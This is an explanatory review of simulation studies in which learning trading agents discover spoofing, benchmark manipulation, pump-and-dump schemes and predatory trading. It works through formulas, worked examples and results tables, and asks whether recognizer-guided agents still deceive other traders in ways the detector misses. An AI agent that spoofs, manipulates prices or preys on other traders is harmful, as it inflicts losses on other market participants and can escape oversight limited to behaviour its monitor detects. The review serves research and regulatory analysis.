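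P(a) = e^(Q_a × (1 − Θ_a)) / the sum of e^(Q_j × (1 − Θ_j)) over all actions j

If cancelling the fake orders has a Q of 3 and an honest alternative has a Q of 2, the agent cancels 73% of the time without guidance. If the recognizer then gives cancelling a Θ of 0.9 and the alternative a Θ of 0, it cancels only 15% of the time.

The formula makes a suspicious action less attractive only if the action's Q is positive. If Q is negative, multiplying it by a small number brings it closer to zero and makes the action more likely.

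| Agent | Mean Θ | Agent's daily profit | Average imbalance trader | Fastest imbalance trader | Average value trader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | 0.000 | $405 | −$1,776 | $2,123 | −$32 |
| No guidance (2,500 shares) | 0.755 | $61,764 | −$756,587 | −$214,718 | $3,413 |
| Reward shaping | 0.072 | $19,987 | −$86,130 | −$10,882 | $263 |
| Action reranking | 0.043 | $21,871 | −$83,964 | −$12,070 | $227 |

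Both methods brought Θ close to zero and eliminated the very large losses. In Byrd's comparison, guided agents kept about a third of the unguided agent's profit, but the unguided run he used, with 2,500-share orders, earned much less than the best one. Compared with the best unguided run, guided agents kept about a sixth.

Byrd says that the guided agents profit "without learning to spoof", but his figures leave room for doubt. They earned about 50 times as much as the restricted agent, and an average imbalance trader lost about 47 times as much to them. In the market with the restricted agent, the fastest imbalance trader makes money and the value traders lose a little. With either the unguided spoofer or the guided agents, the fastest imbalance trader loses money and the value traders make money. The guided agents may have found ways to mislead the imbalance traders that the recognizer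 does not detect. Or they may be posting large buy orders because they want the shares, which would also unbalance the order book. Testing the guided agents with a second recognizer, trained on different spoofers, could help to settle this. Byrd acknowledges that the method can discourage only behaviour that the recognizer detects.

### Do traders stop reading a book that lies?

Byrd's imbalance traders never change their strategy, even though they lose hundreds of thousands of dollars a day. Real firms would change theirs. *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated market, developed at the University of Michigan, in which traders can choose whether to read the order book.

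Some of their traders are zero-intelligence traders, which set prices from their own information and cannot be spoofed. The others, called heuristic belief learners, use recent orders to estimate the chance that an order at a given price will trade. For a buyer considering price P, the estimate is

chance = (A + B) / (A + B + R)

where A is the number of recent offers to sell at P or less, B is the number of recent bids at P or less that traded, and R is the number of recent bids at P or more that failed to trade.

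A spoofer can use a fake order to raise R. Suppose A + B is 5 and R is 5, so the trader estimates a 50% chance of buying at P. The spoofer then posts a bid for 200 units just above P. Once that bid has gone unfilled for long enough, R rises to 205 and the trader's estimate falls to about 2%. The trader concludes that it has to bid higher.

The spoofer follows a fixed rule and keeps buy orders for 200 units just behind the best bid. Spoofing raised prices in every market where some traders read the order book. In markets with 28 traders, the book-readers as a group lost an average of 184 in surplus (their gain from trading, measured against what the asset is worth to them), and the others gained 19. Spoofing added little to the spoofer's profit. Buying one unit cheaply and selling it later made 201.8 on average without spoofing and 206.1 with it.

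The researchers then let all the traders choose their strategies again, knowing that a spoofer was present, and searched for equilibria. These are the shares of book-readers in markets with 65 traders. Some markets had several equilibria.

| Underlying value | Traders' private information | Book-readers without spoofing | Book-readers with spoofing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Good | 71–95% | 70% |
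| Stable | Poor | 94% | 74–80% |
| Volatile | Good | 37% | 0–29% |
| Volatile | Medium | 32–37% | 0% |
| Volatile | Poor | 89% | 71% |

Across both market sizes, traders who read the order book survived in at least one equilibrium in 16 of 18 markets without spoofing and in 14 with it. Most traders therefore do better to keep reading the book and sometimes be fooled, especially if they know little themselves. They stop reading it where it was least useful to begin with. This supports the idea that spoofing can persist after others respond, although the simulation makes spoofing unrealistically safe. The other traders trade only single units and the spoofer reacts instantly, so its fake orders can never fill.

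Traders can also defend themselves while still using the order book. Since the fake orders sit just behind the best bid, traders can ignore the second-best price level. In the markets that Wang and colleagues tested, this barely reduced traders' surplus when there was no spoofer, and when traders could choose this strategy, spoofing no longer significantly reduced their total surplus. A spoofer can move its orders to another level, but they have less effect further from the best price.

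An exchange could hide the best one or two price levels from everyone. That helped traders in markets with moderate shocks, but in the most volatile market, losing that information hurt them more than spoofing did.

### Liquidity

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) added a market maker to this kind of simulation in *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets*. They created nine markets, from very liquid (easy to trade in without moving the price) to very illiquid, by changing the gap between the market maker's buy and sell prices and the spacing of its orders.

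The researchers' spoofer always posts a fake bid for 200 units and an order to sell one unit, and it chooses only the price of the sell order. One version always asks one tick (the smallest price step) above the estimated value. Another uses the best fixed markup found by search, and a third learns its markup with proximal policy optimization, a deep reinforcement learning method. The third version learns how to profit from a spoof that the researchers built in.

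Spoofing earned much less and did less harm in liquid markets. The best fixed markup was 10 ticks in the most liquid market and 140 in the least liquid, so in liquid markets the spoofer made more sales at a smaller profit each. Gu and colleagues give two reasons: the market maker's low-priced sell orders offset the fake bids in the book-readers' estimates, and they undercut the spoofer's own sell order, so the market maker sells first if prices rise. This fits García Arenas's formula, in which the room for manipulation shrinks as the spread narrows.

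Speed helped the spoofer too. A spoofer that returned to the market every 50 time steps on average earned 13% to 35% more than one that returned about every 167, and fewer of its fake orders were filled by accident.

It is unclear how much of this profit comes from spoofing. The researchers compare each market with one that has no spoofer, not with one where the same agent posts its sell orders without the fake bid. The version that asks for one tick made money in all nine markets, even though the average price fell after it arrived. The Michigan experiment did include a comparison without the spoof, and about 98% of the profit in the smaller markets remained.

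### Later learning agents

*From Single to Multi-Agent AI Traders* (Warlick, 2024), a student project that Byrd supervised, is the most direct follow-up to his experiment. It replaced the Q-table with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q and can take in continuous data such as prices. The agent also learned to spoof when it could place and cancel limit orders, but it often learned to make money without spoofing. The short report has not been peer reviewed and does not include how often each outcome occurred.

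Warlick also let several networks share information about their trades before sending orders. If one agent places the fake orders and another sells, neither agent's orders need to look like spoofing. A supervisor would have to test combinations of accounts, and 20 accounts can form more than a million groups.

More recent work studies other questions. *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (2026) trains traders with deep Q-networks and a second learning method, but it models manipulation by rewarding them for following momentum and trading heavily, so they do not discover it by pursuing profit. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025), an agent learns to manipulate through social media posts instead of orders. Byrd (2025) introduces a new simulator, and the questions it lists for such tools still include whether a profit-seeking agent can inadvertently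 learn to manipulate other traders.

Martínez-Miranda, Wang, Gu and their colleagues all built the spoof into their models. Only Byrd's and Warlick's agents put one together from ordinary actions. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025), a proposal for supervising AI in finance, therefore overstates the evidence when it concludes from such simulations that spoofing by agents "arises often".

### How much did the designer supply?

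Byrd made spoofing easy for his agent to discover, though he did not tell it to spoof. Its six actions include every step of a spoofer he had already written. Seven true-or-false facts define its state, so it has at most 128 states and 768 state-action pairs to learn about. Its messages reach the exchange in 33 nanoseconds, while those of the imbalance traders take at least 21 microseconds, more than 600 times as long. The simulation has no fines for spoofing, and the traders the agent deceives do not learn from experience.

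Most of these ingredients also exist in real markets. Every exchange with an order book lets traders post and cancel limit orders, so a designer who includes those actions is not building spoofing into the simulation. Fast firms place their computers next to the exchange's. The Dutch regulator's survey and the Apple data both indicate that real traders act on volume imbalance. A small set of states makes learning quicker, but Warlick's network suggests that an agent can discover spoofing without one.

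The reply is weakest on how much spoofing earns. With Apple's numbers, faking the imbalance earned about 5% more than the best honest plan over two steps. Byrd's best spoofing agent earned about 300 times as much as his restricted one. A learning algorithm will quickly find an advantage as large as Byrd's, even with crude exploration. But it could easily miss a 5% advantage among the random gains and losses of real trading, or lose more money looking for it than spoofing would earn.

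The advantage of Byrd's agent is so large mainly because his imbalance traders keep losing. The Michigan results suggest that many real traders would keep using the order book despite spoofing, but would trust it less or ignore the price levels where spoofers tend to place fake orders. Putting Byrd's agent in a market with traders who can adapt in these ways would show whether it still learns to spoof when the reward for spoofing is smaller.

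## Simulated markets: learning agents that move prices with real trades

Byrd's agent moved prices mainly with orders that never traded, so misleading others cost it very little. An agent can also move a price by buying and selling, but that costs money. In the small book from the first section, a trader who buys 700 shares pays $14,009 and raises the best ask by a cent. If she immediately sells them to the waiting buyers, she gets $13,998, a loss of $11.

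In the experiments below, the money to cover that loss comes from a contract tied to the price, from other traders who chase a rising price, or from a peculiarity in how prices respond to large trades.

### A contract tied to the price

Contracts can refer to many benchmarks besides a closing price. LIBOR, an estimate of the rate at which banks could borrow from each other, was based on figures that the banks themselves reported. Courts convicted several people of manipulating it, and many regulators and academics then called for benchmarks based on actual trades. These may be harder to manipulate, but a trader can still move them by trading at distorted prices.

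Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman (2019), in *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation*, simulated a trader with a reason to do this. Eleven traders buy and sell one security, a unit at a time, for 10,000 time steps. Each returns to the market about every 200 steps and can hold at most 10 units. The benchmark is the average price of all the trades, weighted by volume. Ten of the traders have no stake in it. The eleventh, the manipulator, also holds a contract on 40 units of the benchmark, so its payoff is

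total gain = gain from trading + 40 × benchmark

In other runs the 40 is negative, and the manipulator profits from a lower benchmark.

The manipulator works out a price as an ordinary trader would, then shifts it by a fixed amount in the direction that helps its contract. It can choose a shift of 0, 500, 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 for a security worth about 100,000.

In a simplified case, overpaying to raise the average price is profitable whenever the manipulator's contract covers more units than the whole market trades. Suppose the contract covers 40 units and the manipulator overpays by 2,500 for one unit. If 30 units trade in total, the average price rises by about 83 (2,500 / 30) and the contract gains about 3,333, which is more than the overpayment. If 50 units trade, the average rises by only 50 and the contract gains 2,000, which is less than the overpayment.

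Shearer and colleagues looked for equilibria in three kinds of market, from stable ones where traders have poor information to volatile ones where they have good information. They ran at least 50,000 simulations for each combination of strategies they sampled. In equilibrium, the manipulator chose to shift its price by 2,500 in all three markets.

The table shows how manipulation changed each party's gains. It also includes the counterparty to the manipulator's contract, whom the researchers discuss but did not simulate.

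| | Gain from trading | Gain from the contract | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulator | Falls | Rises by more | Rises |
| Ten other traders | Rises | None | Rises |
| Holder of the opposite contract | None | Falls | Falls |
| Everyone together | Falls | No change | Falls |

The ten other traders gain because the manipulator buys from them at high prices or sells to them at low ones. Total gains from trading still fall, since these prices lead to trades that leave the security with owners who value it less. The reported combined surplus of the eleven traders rises, but it includes the manipulator's contract profit and omits the counterparty's matching loss.

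In Byrd's market, the traders who read the order book lost heavily, which gave them a strong reason to change their behaviour. Here the other traders benefit from the manipulation, so they have no reason to resist or report it, and the victims may never trade in the market where it happens.

The 2019 manipulator follows a rule that the researchers wrote. *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) added strategies generated by deep reinforcement learning. As in 2019, the manipulator lost money in the market but made more than that on the benchmark, while the other traders gained.

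Nobody has to tell a learning agent to shift its prices, but the researchers did give it a large contract whose value it could influence, and they included that contract in its payoff. A real firm could create the same incentive without thinking about manipulation, by training a program to maximize the combined profit of a portfolio of shares and derivatives. Rewarding the program only for its profit on the shares would remove the incentive, but it would also make the program useless for hedging, which uses share trades to offset changes in the derivatives.

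The volume of derivative contracts is often much larger than the volume of trade that sets their benchmark (Zhang, 2018). By the arithmetic above, that should make manipulation attractive, but Zhang shows that the incentive need not be strong if the underlying market is competitive enough. If many traders are ready to sell when a manipulator pushes the price up, the manipulator has to buy far more to move the average. Moving it is probably easier in a simulated market with only eleven traders than in a real one. Real markets can still be vulnerable at particular moments, and India's securities regulator has accused the trading firm Jane Street of exploiting a similar link between shares and index options.

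### Selling to trend followers

To profit, an agent without an outside contract has to sell what it bought for more than it paid, so someone must be willing to buy after the price has risen. In *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, Mizuta (2020) tested whether a program that started with no trading strategy could find such buyers.

The program was a genetic algorithm, a search method that imitates natural selection. Each candidate was a list of 800 instructions to buy one share, sell one share or do nothing. The algorithm started with 10,000 random lists. Mizuta ran every list through a simulated market and ranked the lists by profit. The best 400 survived unchanged. The algorithm replaced most of the others with recombinations of those 400 and altered some of their instructions at random. It repeated this for 1,500 generations, using 15 million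 simulated markets in total.

The market contained 900 other traders. Each forecast the next price from a weighted average of a pull towards the share's fundamental value of 10,000, a continuation of the recent trend, and random noise.

The algorithm found a pump-and-dump that needs no false news. The winning list began with heavy buying, which raised the price. The price kept rising for a while after the agent began buying much less, because the other traders expected the trend to continue. The agent then sold them its shares at the higher prices. Without the agent, the price moved much less.

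Mizuta valued any shares the agent still held at the end at 10,000 each, whatever the market price, so the agent could not book a paper profit by inflating the price of shares it could never have sold.

The other traders were very easy to exploit, though, because most of them mainly followed the price trend. Each trader's weight on the trend is a random number between 0 and 100, while the weights on fundamental value and noise are between 0 and 1. If the price is 2% above the fundamental value and has recently risen by 1%, a trader with the middle value of each weight expects a further rise of about 0.96%, ignoring noise, so the overpricing hardly affects the forecast.

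Unlike any real trader, the algorithm could also replay one market millions of times and fit its list to that market, because every simulation used the same 900 traders and the same random numbers. The result is a fixed schedule that cannot react to anything, and Mizuta acknowledges that nobody could test it on new data. He also ran the full experiment only once. He reasonably argues that this is enough to show that learned manipulation is possible, but one run cannot establish how often a program would discover it.

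For comparison, Mizuta also ran the same algorithm in a backtest, the usual practice of testing a strategy on recorded prices. It mostly bought shares because they were trading below 10,000. It did not learn to push the price up, because its purchases could not change the recorded prices.

Backtesting thus prevents an agent from learning this kind of manipulation, though only by accident. It also prevents an agent from learning how much its own trades cost, so developers have good reason to want something better. In a doctoral thesis, Cho describes a simulated cryptocurrency exchange that responds to an agent's trades while still following an external price series. *Multi-Agent Market Simulation for Deep Reinforcement Learning with High-Frequency Historical Order Streams* (Byrd, 2025) introduces a simulator that combines recorded orders with several kinds of simulated trader, including momentum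 traders, which follow trends. An agent trained in a responsive market can learn to trade more cheaply, but it can also learn to manipulate the market, as Mizuta's algorithm did.

### Profit from price impact alone

In theory, a trader may be able to profit from moving the price without trend followers. A round trip is a series of trades that starts and ends with no shares. If a round trip makes money on average purely because of how the trader's own orders move the price, economists call it a dynamic arbitrage, or price manipulation. Huberman and Stanzl formalized the idea in 2004, and Gatheral studied it in continuous time in 2010.

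Tsaknaki and colleagues use a market in which this is possible. If v is the amount traded in one step, with purchases positive and sales negative, then

new price = old price + f(v) + random noise

price paid or received = old price + κ × v

f(v) = θ × |v|^δ for a purchase, and the same with a minus sign for a sale

The f(v) term is the permanent impact. The κ × v term is the temporary impact, which in this model affects only the current trade.

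The exponent δ is below 1, so the permanent impact is concave, and doubling the size of a trade less than doubles its effect on the price. The researchers set δ to 0.1, so a single purchase of six units moves the price only 1.2 times as far as a purchase of one unit, while six separate purchases of one unit move it six times as far. The trader can therefore raise the price a lot by buying in many small pieces and lower it only a little by selling in a few large ones.

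For a round trip of T steps, the expected cash flow is

expected cash = −[sum over t of f(v_t) × (v_(t+1) + … + v_T) + κ × sum of v_t²]

Each trade's permanent impact is multiplied by the net quantity the trader trades afterwards. An early purchase raises the price of all later trades, and the trader gains because those trades add up to a net sale. The last term is the total cost of temporary impact.

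The researchers' main example has 21 steps, with θ = 0.0001 and κ = 0.0003. If the trader can use only one buying speed and one selling speed, the best plan is to buy 0.184 units in each of the first 18 steps and sell 1.10 units in each of the last 3. The sales are six times as fast as the purchases, so she ends with nothing. Her cash flow is as follows:

| | Cash |
|---|---|
| Selling 3.30 units for more than they cost, before temporary impact | 0.00232 |
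| Temporary impact on the purchases | −0.00018 |
| Temporary impact on the sales | −0.00109 |
| Expected profit | 0.00104 |

The shape of the impact law is what makes this work. With δ = 1, where impact is proportional to size, the formula reduces to

expected cash = (θ/2 − κ) × sum of v_t²

With the same θ and κ, the bracket is −0.00025, so every round trip loses money whatever its pattern.

### Learning compared with estimating

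A trader in this market does not know θ, κ or δ. Tsaknaki and colleagues compared two ways of trading without that knowledge. In one, a model-based trader knows the correct formulas and estimates the three numbers from 500 or 5,000 simulated orders, each traded at a constant speed. It then uses a numerical optimizer to find the best round trip for those estimates.

The learning agent receives only its holdings, the time and the current price, not the formulas. It trains on 500 round trips with deep deterministic policy gradient, a method in which one neural network chooses how much to trade and another estimates how good that choice is. The agent has to close its position at the last step.

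The researchers tested the resulting strategies on 1,000 new round trips at three levels of volatility (the size of the random noise). They also tested the two-speed plan and a more flexible plan from the optimizer, both with the true numbers. The average profits, in units of 0.0001, were:

| Strategy | Low volatility (0.002) | Intermediate (0.003) | High (0.0168) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning agent, 500 round trips | 5 | 5 | 11 |
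| Model-based, 500 orders | −1,071 | −2,562 | −5,942 |
| Model-based, 5,000 orders | 13 | 1 | −4,082 |
| Two-speed plan, true numbers | 13 | 14 | 32 |
| Optimizer, true numbers | 23 | 25 | 48 |

At intermediate volatility the learning agent did better than both model-based traders. At low volatility it did worse than the one with 5,000 orders, which had ten times as much data. At high volatility both model-based traders lost money on average, and the agent's profit was too small to distinguish from chance.

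The agent's lead over the trader with 5,000 orders is uncertain. At intermediate volatility, the agent's average is 4 units higher, but the margin of error on that average is about 5 units either way. The researchers describe the model-based trader's profit as statistically significant at this volatility too, but only 5% of its 100 repetitions gave a result significantly different from zero, about as many as chance alone would produce.

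With equal amounts of data, the agent does far better than the model-based trader, mostly because the model-based trader treats its estimates as exact. At high volatility with 500 orders, its estimate of κ has a standard error of 0.0017, while the true value is 0.0003. Many estimates must therefore be near zero or negative, which makes large trades appear to cost nothing, so the optimizer makes very large trades. A trader that capped its order sizes or allowed for estimation errors would probably lose far less. The comparison also averages the model-based results over 100 separate samples of data, including those that led to very large losses, but gives only one result for the agent at each level of volatility.

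Tsaknaki and colleagues conclude that high volatility prevents a trader from exploiting the arbitrage. This is true for a trader who has to estimate the numbers, because noise ruins the estimates. But expected cash does not depend on volatility, so the two-speed plan has the same expected profit of 0.00104 at every level. At high volatility, a test of 1,000 round trips is too short to detect that profit, and more than 70,000 would be needed to distinguish it from noise. A program might still be earning the profit, but no firm could easily confirm it from its own trading records.

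### Did the agent discover the manipulation?

The agent learned to buy for 20 steps and sell everything in the last one. At every level of volatility, the spread of its profits was about 2.6 times the noise, which suggests that it traded roughly the same amounts each time.

This would be impressive if the agent had worked out that its purchases raise the price of its later sale. The reward it trained on makes that uncertain. As the paper defines it, the reward for each step is

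reward = price × v − κ × v²

Purchases are positive in this model, so money spent buying adds to the reward. The researchers attribute the direction of the agent's trades to this reward formula, because the reward at any single step is highest when the agent buys. When they reversed the sign of the formula's first term, the agent sold first and bought back at the end. This strategy is equally profitable because the market treats purchases and sales symmetrically.

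The agent may therefore have bought because the reward favoured buying, and the rule about closing its position then turned the purchases into a round trip. In this market, almost any buyer who traded slowly would make money that way. When recomputed for 20 equal purchases and one sale, the cash flow is positive at any speed below about 0.14 units a step, with a maximum of 0.00051. The agent could trade up to 15 units a step, so it had to learn to trade in small amounts, but it could learn this without discovering the arbitrage because κ penalizes large trades directly.

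Training the same agent in a market with linear impact would help show whether it is responding to an opportunity in the market or to the reward formula. No round trip is profitable under linear impact, so an agent that still bought for 20 steps would be responding to the formula.

### An assumed law and a passive market

Real markets may not offer this opportunity. Tsaknaki and colleagues cite many studies that found concave impact, but those studies measured the immediate effect of individual trades, while the arbitrage requires the *permanent* part of the impact to be concave. The profit also depends heavily on how concave it is. If the exponent is 0.5 instead of 0.1, with everything else unchanged, the best two-speed plan earns about 0.00006, roughly a twentieth as much.

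The idea is more often used to test models, as the title of Gatheral's paper, *No-Dynamic-Arbitrage and Market Impact*, suggests. If a model allows traders to make money indefinitely by pushing the price up and down, that is a reason to doubt the model. Tsaknaki and colleagues claim only that reinforcement learning can find an opportunity for manipulation if the market contains one, not that it creates manipulation where none is possible.

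A wrong impact law could still cause trouble in practice. If a firm trained an agent to execute large orders in a simulator whose permanent impact is concave, the agent might learn round trips that are profitable only in the simulator. On a real exchange these trades would probably lose money, but they would move prices until someone noticed.

It is also unclear which volatility level is realistic. The researchers used Microsoft's share price in April 2018 to calculate the high level as the volatility over the whole life of a typical large order, but their model adds that much noise at each of the 21 steps. Spread across the steps, the same volatility would be about 0.0037 per step, much closer to the intermediate level, where the agent made a detectable profit.

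In this model, as in García Arenas's, other traders never adapt. Only the agent's trades and random noise move the price. Nobody else sells as the price slowly rises, and the agent can always find a buyer for its whole position at the end. If the agent repeated this pattern, other traders could learn to sell just before it did. Mizuta's trend followers never learn either, however often the agent leaves them with overpriced shares. The traders in the benchmark experiment can change their strategies, but they gain what the manipulator loses.

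Other learning programs would also make the agent's task harder. In the simulations in *Deep Learning to Trade* (2025), AI traders behave broadly as theory predicts, but they earn less than predicted when many of them trade together. Each one's trial and error adds noise to the prices the others learn from. That noise might well hide a profit as small as the one in the 2026 experiment, which was undetectable over 1,000 round trips at high volatility.

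## Predatory trading against predictable traders: models and simulations

The agents in the previous section profited from price moves they caused, but a trader can also profit from a move that someone else is about to cause. If a fund has to sell 100,000 shares this afternoon, its sales will push the price down, and anyone who knows this can sell now and buy back more cheaply later. This is an example of predatory trading, which means profiting from another trader's predictable or forced trades by trading ahead of them or worsening their prices. The fund receives less for its shares because the predator's sales have already lowered the price.

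### A forced sale

The standard model is from Brunnermeier and Pedersen's *Predatory Trading* (2005). Long-term investors in the model buy more of an asset only if its price falls, and they never try to anticipate price moves. A few large traders, such as hedge funds, do try, but each can hold only a limited amount. Without this limit, they would buy until the price equalled the asset's expected value, leaving nothing to exploit. At some point, one or more of the large traders have to sell all their holdings, perhaps because a lender demands repayment, and the other large traders know it.

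In the paper's example there are 40 shares, each with an expected final value of 140. Until then the price is

price = 140 − (40 − shares held by the large traders)

so every share that a large trader sells lowers the price by 1. Two large traders hold 8 shares each and can hold at most 10, which makes the price 116. One of them now has to sell all 8.

The other trader, the predator, wants to end up with 10 shares but starts by selling its 8. The two sell at the same speed, and the price falls to 100. The predator then buys 10 shares, and the price rises back to 110. Without predation the price would also have ended at 110 but would never have fallen below 108.

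If the predator is faster, or the distressed trader hesitates, the predator can sell everything first. The price equation gives these results for the three cases:

| | Distressed trader's proceeds from 8 shares | Predator's gain from preying |
|---|---|---|
| No predation | 896 | 0 |
| Both sell at the same time | 864 | 32 |
| Predator sells first | 832 | 64 |

The predator's gain is exactly the distressed trader's loss, and the long-term investors as a group are no better or worse off.

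The predator can profit by continuing to sell even when the price is already below 110, because the distressed trader is still pushing the price down. When both sell at the same time, the predator sells its last share for about 101 and can buy it back for about 100.50.

In this model, the predator would earn nothing by selling 8 shares and buying them back if nobody else traded. Brunnermeier and Pedersen use this to distinguish predation, which profits from the victim's price impact, from price manipulation, which profits from the trader's own. The learning agent that Tsaknaki and colleagues trained is a manipulator in this sense. They suggest building explicit no-manipulation constraints into execution algorithms, but a constraint that only ruled out profiting from one's own impact would not stop an algorithm from learning to prey on other traders.

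Competition makes predation less severe, because each predator wants to buy back before the others do. Brunnermeier and Pedersen work through cases in which a third of the large traders are in distress and total holdings stay the same. By their formulas, the price falls 3.33 below its final level with two predators, 0.83 with six and 0.26 with eighteen. Even with infinitely many predators, the distressed traders get less than they would from a secret sale, because the price drops before they have sold most of their shares.

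Predation disappears if the other large traders have enough idle money. With two healthy traders and one in distress, this happens when each holds less than half of its position limit. The healthy traders then compete to buy immediately, and the distressed trader gains by announcing its sale. But large traders won't usually keep that much money idle, since it earns nothing except in a crisis.

Predators can also cause the distress they exploit. Suppose a trader has to sell if its wealth falls below some level. The trader may survive if one rival fails but not if four do, because more forced sales and fiercer predation push the price further down. In one of Brunnermeier and Pedersen's examples, one trader's failure can cause three others to fail. The same example has another equilibrium in which only the first trader fails, so the outcome depends partly on what everyone expects.

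Brunnermeier and Pedersen interpret the stock market crash of 1987 as an example of predatory trading. Many institutions at the time used portfolio insurance, a strategy that sells mechanically as prices fall. According to the official Brady Report, other institutions sold in anticipation of this selling, and their sales set off more of it. Brunnermeier and Pedersen conclude that a firm should keep its risk rules confidential and flexible.

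### When rivals hold back

In that model, what one large trader loses another gains, so a truce between them would not increase their combined profit. Carlin, Lobo and Viswanathan, in *Episodic Liquidity Crises*, add a cost of trading fast, which gives them a reason to hold back. Their price is

price = U + γX + λY

where U is the asset's underlying value, X is the large traders' total holdings and Y is the speed at which they are buying. The γ term is permanent impact and the λ term is temporary impact.

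Without a predator, a seller does best to sell at a constant rate. If a predator knows how much the seller has to sell and by when, both rush to sell early, and the predator later buys back. In one of the paper's examples, the seller has to sell one unit in one period, with γ = 10 and λ = 1. The predator sells short (sells borrowed shares) about 0.44 units in the first two-thirds of the period and buys them back in the last third. When the predator starts buying, the seller has sold a little less than half of its unit.

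Selling at a constant rate without a predator would cost the distressed trader 6, measured against the starting price. With the predator, it costs about 8.4. The predator gains 1.6 of the extra 2.4, and the rest goes to the long-term investors, who buy at prices that the rush to sell has lowered. For any values of γ and λ, the predator gains between half and four-fifths of the victim's extra cost. Two traders who might each be in distress one day are therefore better off, on average, if neither preys on the other.

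In this model, traders help each other only by not preying, which lets the trader in distress sell steadily. Suppose that once either trader breaks the truce, both prey at every later opportunity. If each has a 10% chance of distress in any period, then under the formula that Carlin and colleagues derive, the truce in this example holds only if both value next period's money at 95% or more of this period's. If the chance is 50%, 73% is enough, because each expects to need help soon. If one trader has a 5% chance and the other 20%, the truce fails however patient they are, because the safer trader would pass up profits far more often than it received protection.

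The profit from preying grows with the square of the amount the victim has to sell, while the future value of the truce stays the same. When emergencies vary in size, the traders can therefore do best by sparing each other in those below a threshold size and preying in larger ones. They accept predation above the threshold and go back to cooperating afterwards. If the sizes follow a normal distribution, the threshold for a barely sustainable truce is 1.37 standard deviations, so the traders would prey in about 17% of emergencies. Dealing with each other in several markets makes the truce easier to sustain, but when it breaks down, it does so in all of them.

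Carlin and colleagues illustrate the idea with a bond sale in August 2004. Citigroup sold 11 billion euros of European government debt within minutes and, according to rival traders, bought some of it back at lower prices less than an hour later. Other bond houses complained that the bank had broken an unspoken agreement.

These dealers knew each other, and the traders in the model also know who is in distress and who has preyed on whom. On an exchange where orders are anonymous, a victim can't tell whom to punish, so a program that sells there probably can't rely on other traders to hold back. Carlin and colleagues suggest comparing currency trading before and after it became electronic to see how much such relationships matter.

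### What equal slices reveal

Few traders have to sell everything at once, but many have to trade more than the order book can absorb. They use execution algorithms, which split a large order into small ones. The simplest schedule divides the order equally over time:

shares in each slice = total shares / number of slices

Traders call this constant-rate schedule TWAP, after the time-weighted average price. According to *Reinforcement Learning in Queue-Reactive Models* (2025), it is the best schedule if permanent and temporary impact are both proportional to size and the price otherwise moves at random with constant volatility. It is also best for the undisturbed seller in Carlin and colleagues' model, but it is very easy for other traders to recognise.

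Suppose a fund sells 12,000 shares in an hour, 1,000 every five minutes. After three sales, an observer who has picked them out from the other trades can predict the time, direction and size of the fourth. But the observer can't see how many shares are left to sell. If the whole order was for only 3,000 shares, a predator who sells short after the third sale gets no further price drop from the fund's selling. Waiting for more sales makes the pattern more certain but leaves less of the order to exploit, since half of the 12,000 shares are gone after six sales.

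*Strategic Execution in the Presence of an Uninformed Arbitrageur* (2008) models an arbitrageur who doesn't know a trader's position and tries to infer it from price movements. The trader can save a great deal by keeping the position secret, but the trading schedule that reveals the least about it may not be the one with the least price impact.

A learning algorithm could be the predator. *When AI Trading Agents Compete* (2025) describes a market maker trained by reinforcement learning in a market with a TWAP program. The market maker's state includes whether the program is absent, buying or selling. According to the paper, such an agent should learn to trade ahead of the program, building up shares when the program is buying and reducing its holdings when the program is selling. The program at first started at random times around the middle of a 300-second session, and later always started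 at 150 seconds.

This design tests only how an agent uses knowledge of a large order, because the agent never has to detect the order. Detection would probably be the hard part on an exchange. People can also exploit a predictable program. Two day traders in Norway profited from the way a program run by the broker Timber Hill changed its prices.

Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, argues that AI will make the problem more one-sided because AI agents can learn how people think and respond, while people may be unable to anticipate the agents. If that is right, people will be easier to prey on and will find it harder to prey on the agents. This argument is theoretical, and the older models show that ordinary knowledge of a trader's deadline is enough to prey on that trader.

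### Hiding the schedule

The fund can defend itself by varying the size of its slices, but this costs more. When temporary impact per share is proportional to slice size, the impact cost of each slice grows with the square of its size. Suppose the fund sells either 500 or 1,500 shares at each step, with equal probability, instead of always 1,000. The average squared size rises from 1,000,000 to 1,250,000, so temporary impact costs 25% more on average.

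Whether randomizing is worth the extra cost depends on how much predation it prevents. In the example from Carlin and colleagues, temporary impact accounts for 1 of the undisturbed seller's cost of 6. Raising that by 25% would add 0.25, about a tenth of the 2.4 that predation costs the seller. But randomizing wouldn't help much in that example, because the predator already knows the amount and the deadline. It is more useful against an observer who sees only the pattern of trades.

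*Randomization in Optimal Execution Games* (2025) models a market in which each trader can base its schedule on private randomness as well as public information. Private randomness can help a trader only if rivals watch its trades and react. Rivals who fix their schedules in advance respond to the trader's average behaviour, so the trader could avoid the extra impact of randomizing by trading that average instead.

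Irregular slices also leave the direction visible, because all twelve are still sales. The fund could disguise its direction by sometimes buying, but it would pay the spread each time.

Brunnermeier and Pedersen discuss ways to hide a fund's position from predators. The fund can spread its business over several brokers so that none sees all of it, and rules can let it report its positions late or only in summary. But a fund that needs a loan to avoid a forced sale may have to show lenders its position, which is the information a predator wants. If the information has to come out, Brunnermeier and Pedersen recommend giving it to as many traders as possible, because predation is milder when more predators compete.

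### Speculators who inflate a price together

Forced sellers are predictable because they have no choice, and trend followers because of habit. Mizuta's genetic algorithm exploited trend followers on its own. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou 2026, joint work with Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji) describes a model in which several learning algorithms exploit them together.

The model has three main kinds of trader:

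- Positive-feedback investors buy after the price has risen and sell after it has fallen.
- Arbitrageurs trade against mispricing, but only up to a limit.
- A small number of informed speculators know about changes in the asset's value.

When good news arrives, the speculators buy heavily, and the price rises above what the news justifies. The speculators then sell to the feedback investors, and the price comes back down. Bad news can start the same sequence in reverse.

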